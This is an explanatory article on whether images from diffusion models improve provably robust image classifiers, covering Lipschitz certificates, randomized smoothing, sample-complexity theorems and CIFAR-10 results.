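# Generated Training Data for Certified and Provably Robust Networks

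## What is a provably robust classifier, and what is a generated training image?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score is its prediction. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well, but a change too faint for a person to see can alter the prediction. A provably robust classifier, or certified network, comes with a procedure that can prove, for a given image, that no change below a stated size will alter the prediction. Certified networks misclassify more images than ordinary networks do, and the procedure succeeds for only some of the images they classify correctly. Several research groups have tried to increase the number of images that are both classified correctly and proven robust by training certified networks on generated images. These come from a generative model, which can produce any number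 of them once it has learned from the original training set.

Most of the experiments use two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but a hundred classes, so each class has only 500 training images and 100 test images (*Let Training Guide Selection*, 2026). Both test sets have 10,000 images, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 images.

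### Perturbations and their size

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, define an adversarial perturbation as a change to the input, smaller than some chosen constant, after which the highest score no longer belongs to the true class. Nearly all work in this field measures the size of the change with one of two norms. The change can be written as a list of numbers, one for each color value in the image, where color values run from 0 to 1. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of this list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value in the list. A limit on the l-infinity norm lets an attacker alter every value at once, each by a little. A limit on the l2 norm restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker may concentrate in one value or spread over all of them.

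The limit is called the radius, written epsilon. Two radii recur in this literature, 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 36/255 in the l2 norm. Computers store each color value as one of 256 brightness levels, so 1/255 is a change of one level. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all. At l-infinity 8/255, an attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels. At l2 36/255, which is about 0.141, the attacker may shift a single value by up to 36 levels, or all of them by roughly two thirds of a level. The largest change allowed at l-infinity 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, about twelve times the l2 radius. Certified accuracies under the two limits therefore measure robustness to different changes, and a lower figure at l-infinity 8/255 does not mean the method is worse.

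The l2 radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose it so that the l2 ball would have about the same volume as the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. The paper multiplies the l-infinity radius by the square root of d/π, where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels, but about 63/255 if d is 3,072, the number of color values. Later work doesn't depend on this derivation because everyone uses the same radius, but the radius is a convention and doesn't mark the point at which changes become visible.

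### What certified accuracy counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA), is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the proof also succeeds at the stated radius. Both conditions are necessary because a certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same under small changes, so a misclassified image can also have a valid certificate. For example, a network that outputs "cat" for every input is stable at any radius, but its clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%.

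The true robust accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change up to that radius. It lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and researchers generally cannot compute it. For standard networks with ReLU units (which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero), checking a single image exactly is an NP-complete problem, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks. Researchers therefore bound the true figure from both sides. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a certificate tests a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so it misses some stable images. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack searches for a harmful change and may overlook one that exists.

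Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attack has perturbed, supplies only the upper bound on robust accuracy, and later attacks have often lowered such bounds. The lower bound, certified accuracy, can be far too low. When a change raises certified accuracy, that figure alone does not show whether the network became more stable or the same stability became easier to prove.

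A certificate can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the theorem concerns real numbers, whereas the certifier is a program that may contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an l2 radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that radius. This fault was in the implementation rather than the mathematics, but published certified accuracies depend on implementations too.

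### Three families of certificate

A Lipschitz-constrained network is built or trained so that its class scores can change by at most a known multiple of any change in its input. A small change to the input therefore cannot erase a large lead for the top class. Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network, and the guarantee is deterministic. Most work with generated images uses this kind of network.

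Interval-bound training starts from the set of all permitted inputs. Under an l-infinity limit, that set is a box, with a lowest and a highest possible value for each color value. The method then computes lower and upper bounds for each unit, layer by layer. If one unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. At the last layer, the certificate holds if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. These bounds are valid but can be wider than necessary. If the two units in the example always move in step, their difference is constant, yet the computed interval still runs from 0.1 to 0.5. This excess width accumulates over the layers. Training on the worst-case bounds pushes the network toward weights that keep the boxes small. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial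 Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) use the term convex bound propagation for this approach and related methods that add linear programming to get tighter bounds.

Randomized smoothing can be applied to any network without changing it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the majority class. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. Because the noise is sampled randomly, the certificate holds only with high probability, and Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, give 0.1% as the usual rate of false certificates. Classifying so many copies also takes a lot of computation, so researchers typically test these methods on only 1% of the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Altstidl and colleagues add that smoothing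 had not achieved considerable robustness in the l-infinity norm.

### The Lipschitz certificate

The Lipschitz certificate is short enough to derive in full. Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x. The network is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm if, for every change δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

Let M be the margin at x, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. What matters is how quickly a change can close the gap between the winner and some rival. The gap is one score minus another, and the most efficient way to close it, for a given total movement of the scores, is to lower the winner and raise the rival by equal amounts. If each moves by a, the scores have moved a distance of √2 · a and the gap has shrunk by 2a. The gap thus shrinks by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, and the scores move by at most L‖δ‖. At x + δ the winner still leads every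 rival by at least

M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

This stays positive as long as the change is shorter than

radius = M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. To certify the l2 radius 36/255 for a network with L = 1, the margin must be at least √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. An image on which the winning class leads by 0.5 has a certified radius of about 0.35, well above the required 0.141. An image on which it leads by 0.15 has a certified radius of only 0.106 and counts as a failure, even if the prediction is correct and no attack can change it. In the l-infinity norm, each score can move by the full L times epsilon independently of the others, so the factor √2 becomes 2. A margin of about 0.063 is then enough for 8/255, provided that L is measured in that norm.

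A margin indicates robustness only when divided by L. Multiplying every score of a network by ten makes both the margins and L ten times larger, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues give an example using one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, classified it with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

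Designers can bound L in advance because the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input. The product is easy to compute but can be very loose. Ten layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 2.6, which raises the margin needed at 36/255 from 0.20 to 0.52, even if no real input meets the worst case in all ten layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where the looseness arises in an ordinary network trained without regard to certificates. Nearly all of it came from multiplying the layer bounds, which gave a product about 40 times their estimate of the whole network's true constant. The gap between that constant and the steepest slope near the image was a factor of only 1.1, and the gap between that slope and the smallest perturbation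 an attack found was a factor of 1.8.

This is why one cannot usefully certify an ordinary network after training. Training has to include the constraint and a loss that rewards margins large enough for the target radius. Both tend to lower accuracy. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that if training demands an extremely large radius, the best solution is a constant function, which gives every image the same label.

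### How a diffusion model produces labeled images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a real image and adjusts a neural network to recover the clean image from the noisy one, given the noise level. In a class-conditional model, the network also receives the image's label. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes a common way to do this: a trainable encoder turns the label into a vector of the same kind as the one that represents the noise level, and the model adds the two. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and a label such as "horse", then applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Starting from different noise produces a different image of a horse.

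Each generated image therefore comes with a label. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated CIFAR-10 images with EDM, the "elucidating" diffusion model that Karras and colleagues published in 2022. Each image took about 20 denoising steps, and they used up to 50 million images, a thousand for every real training image. Altstidl and colleagues took their generated images from the same source.

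The diffusion model that generated these images was trained only on the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. This keeps comparisons fair, because any gain has to come from better use of the same photographs. *CIFAKE* (2023) instead used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to build an artificial counterpart of CIFAR-10, also with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a vast collection of captioned images from the web, so a classifier that gained from its images would be gaining indirectly from outside data. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) suggest that making better use of the training set requires new images that come from the same distribution and complement the originals without duplicating them.

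The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. One passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated images through a fixed, pretrained network called Inception, records the feature vector for each image, and summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its vectors. Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries coincide. On CIFAR-10 the older denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) reached 3.17 and EDM 1.79. Wang and colleagues note that the eye cannot tell the images of the two models apart. The measure does pick up cruder faults: in their tests EDM scored 35.54 with five denoising steps and 1.82 with twenty.

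FID compares two sets of images as populations, here 50,000 generated images and the original training images. A generator that merely copied the training set would therefore score almost perfectly but add nothing new. A low FID also does not mean that any particular image matches its label.

### Wrong labels

Some generated images carry the wrong label. The model may produce something closer to a dog when the label was "cat", or an image that doesn't clearly belong to any class. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, which covers generated handwritten digits, a classifier assigned the intended label to 99.5% of the images overall but classified 2% of the intended sevens as threes.

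Generating correctly labeled photographs is harder. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), a separately trained classifier agreed with the intended label on 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 images from an EDM model. The remaining 6% may include the classifier's own mistakes, since classifiers of this kind also mislabel several percent of real photographs. Errors in the EDM model's training labels also carry over to the generated images. When ten wrongly labeled training images were added for every hundred correct ones, agreement fell to 84.2%, and with equal numbers of each it fell to 40.6%.

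An unconditional diffusion model generates images without being given a class, so a classifier has to label them afterwards. Gowal and colleagues labeled their images this way, and they list an accurate labeling classifier among the conditions under which generated data helps. However, in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), different networks gave different labels to as many as 10% of the images from a DDPM.

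A wrong label does somewhat more harm in certified training than in ordinary training, because the loss trains the network to predict the wrong class with a margin, and so throughout a ball around the image. Most groups therefore filter their generated images. Hu and colleagues scored each image by the probability that a classifier assigned to its intended label and dropped the lowest 20%. When Wang and colleagues needed only a million images, they generated five million and kept the top-scoring 20% of each class. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), which used artificial CIFAR-10 images for a different purpose, discarded an image only when a group of classifiers gave another class a probability above 0.9, and then set quotas to preserve the mixture of easy, ambiguous and difficult cases. The quotas address a drawback of filtering by confidence, which removes hard images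 along with mislabeled ones. Altstidl and colleagues drew their million images at random from Wang and colleagues' five million, so that the filtering classifier's biases would not affect the result.

### Training data or test-time denoiser

Robustness research also uses diffusion models at test time. In purification, the diffusion model denoises each incoming image before the classifier processes it. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes tens of times the usual computation for every prediction. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier, combined with randomized smoothing. When either kind of system is certified, the certificate applies to a system that includes the diffusion model.

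A diffusion model that only supplies training images plays no such role and can be deleted when training ends. The certificate depends only on the finished classifier's weights and the test image. Bad generated images can lower clean or certified accuracy, but they cannot make a sound certificate false.

Generated images were worth trying on certified networks because they had markedly improved adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with and without a million EDM images, and its accuracy under attack at l-infinity 8/255 was 63.35% with them and 54.37% without. Altstidl and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to networks whose robustness can be proved.

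## What does theory say about how much data provable robustness needs?

There is a theoretical reason to expect extra images to help certified networks. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a classifier can need far more training examples to be robust than to be accurate on unperturbed inputs. They were motivated by the observation that robustness on CIFAR-10 carried over poorly to new images. An adversarially trained network fitted the perturbed training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of the perturbed test images correctly, compared with about 87% of the clean ones.

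### Two Gaussian classes

The proof concerns an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1, centered at θ and −θ respectively, where θ is an unknown vector with d entries. To draw an example x, one picks a label y at random and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of yθ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ is a constant c times d^¼, which can be several times the size of an entry of θ for an input as large as a CIFAR image.

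One training example is enough for high clean accuracy. With w = yx, the classifier labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. Each entry of w is mostly noise, but the inner product adds up the weak signal from all d entries. The total signal is θ·θ = d, and the total noise is typically about σ²√d = c²d. If c is small enough, the signal outweighs the noise and the error is at most 1% for any d.

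An l-infinity attacker can defeat this classifier by shifting every entry of the input by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w, or roughly εσd, while the signal is d. A classifier built from one example therefore resists only attacks with ε below about 1/σ, a limit that shrinks as d grows. Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in w by √n, which reduces the drop in score to about εσd/√n. This drop is smaller than the signal once n exceeds a multiple of ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice for any ε up to 1/4. For a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of input values doubles the number of examples needed.

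### Why a better learner does not escape the bound

Averaging is a crude method, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can reduce the amount of data needed by more than a logarithmic factor. If the entries of θ are drawn at random from a standard Gaussian, and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same label.

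The proof uses Bayes' rule to show that, given n training examples, θ follows a Gaussian centered at a vector z, the average of the yx values shrunk toward zero. Given only this data, new examples from classes +1 and −1 therefore follow Gaussians of the same shape, centered at z and −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add z to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

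Each entry of z has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is typically about √(2 log d) times that. When n is small compared with σ², the largest entry is about √(2n log d)/σ, which stays below ε until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the bound.

The argument holds for any learning algorithm, so it applies to certified training too. Certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, so a data shortage limits both. In this model, ε²√d examples are also enough for certified accuracy. A linear classifier is stable at an input exactly when its score exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so one can certify every stable input. Certificates for deep networks miss some stable images, and more data may not fix this.

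### How far the result reaches

The theorem covers only the l-infinity norm, whereas Lipschitz-constrained networks usually have l2 certificates. In the same model, an attacker limited to an l2 change of length r can lower the score by at most r times the length of w, or about rσ√d. This is small compared with d as long as r is well below d^¼, so for any fixed l2 radius, a single example is enough once the dimension is large. Real images may behave differently, but the two-Gaussian theorem gives no reason to expect certification at an l2 radius of 36/255 to need more data than clean accuracy does.

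The result also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every input value is +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. However, a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and can learn from one example. Rounding helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that their bound could be avoided for photographs if the noise is smaller than in the model or if the learner has prior information about the classes, for instance through its architecture.

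*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that for some families of classifiers, no finite number of examples is enough for robust learning. According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Chen and colleagues proved that more training data can widen the gap between a robust model and a standard one. However, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability under perturbation, and only the accuracy part involves labels. With enough unlabeled images, robust learning can therefore need almost as few labeled images as ordinary learning.

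### Convergence for Lipschitz-constrained networks

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) gives a more favorable result for networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant. As the number of independent training examples grows, the lowest training loss these networks can reach converges to the lowest expected loss they can reach on new examples. The result requires a Lipschitz loss and bounded inputs, such as images.

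It rests on the Glivenko–Cantelli property. For one function chosen in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that its average loss on a large sample approaches its true average. Training, however, chooses the function after the sample is drawn, and may choose one whose loss is low on those examples but high on average. A family of functions has the Glivenko–Cantelli property if the sample average approaches the true average for all its members at once. On a large sample, the two averages are then close whichever member training chooses. Functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant have the property because they cannot change abruptly, so a low loss at one image guarantees a fairly low loss at nearby images. An unconstrained network can be right on every training image and wrong on the images between them, however large the sample.

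This convergence doesn't contradict the bound for Gaussian classes, because it describes the limit of unlimited data. It gives no rate, so we can't use it to judge whether 50,000 images are nearly enough or far too few. The limiting loss may also be high, and the result applies to the loss, not to accuracy, which jumps when a score crosses zero. Béthune and colleagues trained a Lipschitz-constrained network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so the constraint alone does not prevent memorization.

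They do derive a bound on the number of examples for two-class problems if the classifier may abstain whenever its score is below a threshold m. For a 1-Lipschitz function, a score of at least m certifies a radius of m, so abstentions correspond to failed certificates. The bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way; the number of examples that guarantees a low test error grows with it. Here the VC dimension lies between

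(1/m)^d · V/B and (3/m)^d · V/B,

where V is the volume of the input set and B that of the unit ball in d dimensions. Both limits are finite and don't depend on the size of the network. But for d = 3,072, m = 36/255 and inputs anywhere in the box from 0 to 1, the lower one already exceeds 10^6000. Photographs fill only a minute part of that box, so the real requirement is presumably far smaller. The formula just cannot say how much smaller.

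Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set and varied the temperature, a factor that multiplies the network's scores before the loss is computed. Raising the temperature has the same effect as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant. At low temperatures the generalization gap was small, but accuracy leveled off at a low value. At high temperatures the network fitted the training set better but needed more images to close the gap. How much a certified network benefits from more data therefore depends partly on the temperature.

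### A ceiling from overlapping classes

If images of different classes lie too close together, no amount of data will make a classifier robust on all of them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that this is a substantial part of the difficulty on CIFAR-10. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can reach, and it is positive when the same input can belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness can raise the lowest reachable error, even when every input has a definite label. For example, if cats lie on one side of a point on a line and dogs on the other, the Bayes error is zero, but no classifier can be right everywhere within a distance ε of each cat and each dog near the border.

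To estimate the loss, Zhang and Sun blurred each class's distribution by spreading every input evenly over its permitted perturbations, then assigned each point to the most likely class. They blurred the result again and counted every point that both classes now reached as lost. They then added the chance of a wrong label at the remaining points. For CIFAR-10 at l-infinity 2/255, the total was 32.51%, which limits certified accuracy to 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they knew of was 62.84%.

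The calculation requires the probability density of each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each available image and adds up the bumps. With 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, wide bumps can overlap even when the classes don't. The formula can also overstate the loss. If two classes on a line are separated by a gap of 2.5ε, a boundary in the middle is 1.25ε from the nearest input on either side, so perfect robust accuracy is possible. But the double blurring still makes the classes overlap where the once-blurred density is positive. The 67.49% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate, not a proven limit.

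Researchers disagree about whether the classes overlap at all. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the CIFAR-10 classes are separable, in which case a Lipschitz-constrained function can classify them without error. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabeled. Neither point settles the question, because separation among the images in a dataset doesn't prove that the underlying classes are separate, and an image that confuses annotators doesn't necessarily have an image of another class within 2/255 of it.

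Published certified accuracies can be compared with the estimated ceiling of 67.49% at l-infinity 2/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 62.7% as the highest deterministic certified accuracy at that radius in its comparison, which is below the ceiling. Its own Lipschitz-constrained network kept 68.8% accuracy under attack at the same radius, slightly above the ceiling, but accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The network's certified accuracy of 70.6% at l2 36/255 does not contradict the ceiling either, because that l2 ball does not contain the l-infinity box. An l2 certificate covers the whole box only from a radius of about 111/255, and at 108/255 the network's certified accuracy was 42.5%. The comparison leaves out randomized smoothing, so it does not settle whether a certified classifier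 can exceed the ceiling. A smoothed classifier with certified accuracy above 67.49% at l2 111/255 would do so.

Both kinds of limit can loosen if a classifier only has to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* constructs a case in which a classifier allowed to fail on a small share of perturbations needs only as much data as ordinary learning. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relates the accuracy ceiling for this weaker goal to the ceiling for withstanding all perturbations within a much smaller radius.

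### Generated images are not fresh samples

The theorems on sample size assume that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Images from a diffusion model come from the model's own distribution, which its developers fitted to 50,000 photographs. As the number of generated images grows, the training loss of a Lipschitz-constrained network converges to its average loss over the generator's distribution, but its average loss on real images can still differ. If the labels are right and moving an image by a distance t changes its loss by at most Kt, the two averages differ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. That distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated images to turn their distribution into the real one, and sampling more images doesn't reduce it.

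In the two-Gaussian problem, suppose that someone estimates θ from n examples, then draws a million new ones from a Gaussian around the estimate. Averaging the new examples recovers the estimate, including its error, rather than θ. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers this procedure because fitting a generator, sampling from it and training on the samples is still a way of turning n examples into a classifier. For CIFAR-10, n remains 50,000 however many images are generated.

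Generated images can still help, because the bound applies to the best possible learner and actual training may fall well short of that. The generator's architecture may also contribute prior information about images, which is one of the ways around the bound that Schmidt and colleagues describe. An experiment by Gowal and colleagues suggests that poor use of the original data is part of the problem. They fitted a Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from these fits, which contained no information beyond the mean and covariance of each class. Adding these images to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.93 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.39 across ten baseline runs.

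Gowal and colleagues also state conditions under which training on generated images alone would match training on the true distribution. They assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the radius of each other, which excludes the kind of overlap that Zhang and Sun describe. For a network of limited capacity, it is then enough that the labeling classifier is right on every realistic image and that the generator's distribution equals the true one. For a network of unlimited capacity, the generator's distribution can differ from the true one, as long as it gives some probability to every region of realistic images and the generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the radius of a realistic one but has a different label.

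No actual generator fully meets these conditions, but they are sufficient, not necessary. Even when the classifier that labeled the generated images was only 74.47% accurate, adding those images raised a network's accuracy under attack from 54.44% to 58.15%. Gowal and colleagues also checked whether generators just copy their training images. They took equal numbers of training, test and generated images and found each generated image's nearest neighbor in the feature space of the Inception network. For the DDPM, 29.29% of the neighbors were training images and 29.17% were test images, so its images were no closer to the training images than to unseen ones. For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the shares were 90.34% and 3.91%. Gowal and colleagues caution that this distance is an inaccurate measure.

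Their analysis concerns adversarial training, but the distinction by capacity matters for certified networks too. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* attributes Lipschitz-constrained networks' difficulty in learning large margins to their limited capacity. By Gowal and colleagues' reasoning, such networks have less capacity to spare for unrealistic images, so they depend more on a generator whose distribution is close to the real one.

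## How much do generated images help randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing doesn't constrain the network, so limited capacity is less of an obstacle than it is for Lipschitz-constrained networks. The difficulty is that the network has to recognize the same object in almost all of thousands of noisy copies. Extra training images help, as researchers showed with real photographs in 2019 and with generated images in 2021. In the 2021 comparison, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points higher with generated images, but the baseline comes from a different paper.

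### From votes to a radius

The network that classifies the noisy copies is called the base classifier, and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an image x receives the top class, the one that wins the majority vote. If p is above one half, the prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 0.5, 1 for 0.841 and 2 for 0.977. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee in 2019. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. If the runner-up's probability q is less than 1 − p, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(q).

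For a given p, the base classifier that is easiest to mislead has a flat boundary. Suppose it returns the top class on one side of a plane and the rival on the other, and x lies on the top-class side at a distance b from the plane. A noisy copy of x lands on the wrong side only if the noise moves it more than b toward the plane, so p = Φ(b/σ), or b = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). An attacker who moves x straight toward the plane ties the vote after a distance b. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, implies that no other base classifier with the same p can lose its majority after a shorter move.

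Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove the same result by showing that a change of length r in the input can change Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, which is a Lipschitz property. The smoothing certificate therefore resembles the Lipschitz certificate, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin, but its Lipschitz constant comes from the noise instead of the network's weights.

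Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the candidate class, then 10,000 new copies to count how often the network returns that class. The count gives a lower confidence bound, a value that lies below the true p with at least 99.9% probability. This bound replaces p in the formula. If it isn't above one half, the classifier abstains and the image counts as a failure.

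At σ = 0.25, certifying an image at an l2 radius of 110/255 (about 0.431, or 1.725 times σ) requires a lower bound on p of at least Φ(1.725), which is about 0.958. That takes about 9,640 of the 10,000 votes. An image that gets 9,500 votes has a certified radius of only 0.39, so it isn't certified at 110/255.

The number of copies also limits the radius. At σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a lower bound of only 0.933 and a radius of 0.375, while a unanimous vote of 10,000 gives 0.9993 and 0.80, the largest radius this setup can certify. A larger σ allows larger radii but makes every copy harder to recognize, so accuracy at small radii falls.

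### Training a network for noise

At σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts each color value by about 64 of the 256 brightness levels. Its l2 length over all 3,072 values is about 13.9, roughly 32 times the certified radius of 0.431. A network trained only on clean photographs classifies such noisy images poorly, so training has to include the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added noise to the training images and left the labels unchanged.

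Carmon and colleagues used stability training instead. Let s(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for x, and s_y(x) the probability of the correct class y. The loss is

−log s_y(x) + β · E[KL(s(x) ‖ s(x + δ))],

where E is the average over random noise δ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image, and the second rewards giving the same answer on the noisy one. They set β to 6. The second term does not involve the label, so an image can teach stability even if nobody knows what it shows.

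The choice of loss matters a lot. When Carmon and colleagues switched a ResNet-110 from training on noisy images to stability training, clean accuracy fell by roughly 3 points, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose by 13. A comparison that changes both the loss and the data therefore gives little evidence about the effect of the data.

### Half a million extra photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures from image search engines. Carmon and colleagues took more training images from this collection. They removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images, then trained a classifier to recognize the ten classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten. The labels for these pictures, called pseudo-labels, came from a network trained only on the CIFAR-10 training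 set, with a test accuracy of 96.0%.

They then trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 with the stability loss, on batches that were half CIFAR-10 and half new photographs. With the same network and loss, adding the photographs raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at an l2 radius of 0.435, which is just large enough to cover every l-infinity change of 2/255. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. These are medians of three runs, and the certified figures varied by about half a point in either direction, much less than the 5.2-point gain.

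The network with extra photographs also trained for longer, 156,000 steps against the baseline's 19,500, but this probably doesn't explain the gain. Carmon and colleagues trained the baseline for up to 400 passes over CIFAR-10, about as many as the longer run made, and saw no improvement when they evaluated it on a tenth of the test set.

The same photographs helped the smoothed classifier far more than they helped ordinary training without noise, where test accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.4%. The two-Gaussian problem would suggest a smaller benefit for smoothing, since a small l2 radius there does not require much extra data. One possible reason for the difference is that smoothing makes the network solve a harder problem than l2 robustness itself, because it has to classify images under noise whose l2 norm is many times the radius.

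Carmon and colleagues also proved that extra examples in the two-Gaussian problem need no true labels. A rough classifier built from a few labeled examples assigns pseudo-labels, and one then averages the pseudo-labeled examples as before. A wrong label reverses the sign of an example's signal, but as long as right labels clearly outnumber wrong ones, the average still points in the right direction, and its noise shrinks as examples accumulate. Irrelevant examples, which contain no signal, do more harm. If only a share α of the extra examples is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so it quadruples when half are irrelevant.

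Several further experiments bear on what generated images would have to provide:

- **Labels.** On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, replacing the pseudo-labels of 531,000 extra images with their true labels raised robust accuracy by at most one point.
- **Relevance.** When Carmon and colleagues replaced part of the 500,000 photographs with random pictures from the same collection, a mixture that was half relevant still helped. At 20% relevant, the smoothed classifier did worse than with no extra images. Adversarial training suffered less from irrelevant pictures.
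- **Number.** A random 100,000 of the photographs gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the training carefully enough at each size to establish a trend.
- **Altered copies.** Two strong forms of data augmentation, Cutout and AutoAugment, left certified accuracy essentially unchanged, although both help ordinary training.

The last result suggests that variations on the existing photographs are not enough. A generator would have to produce images that differ from its training images in ways that matter for the classifier.

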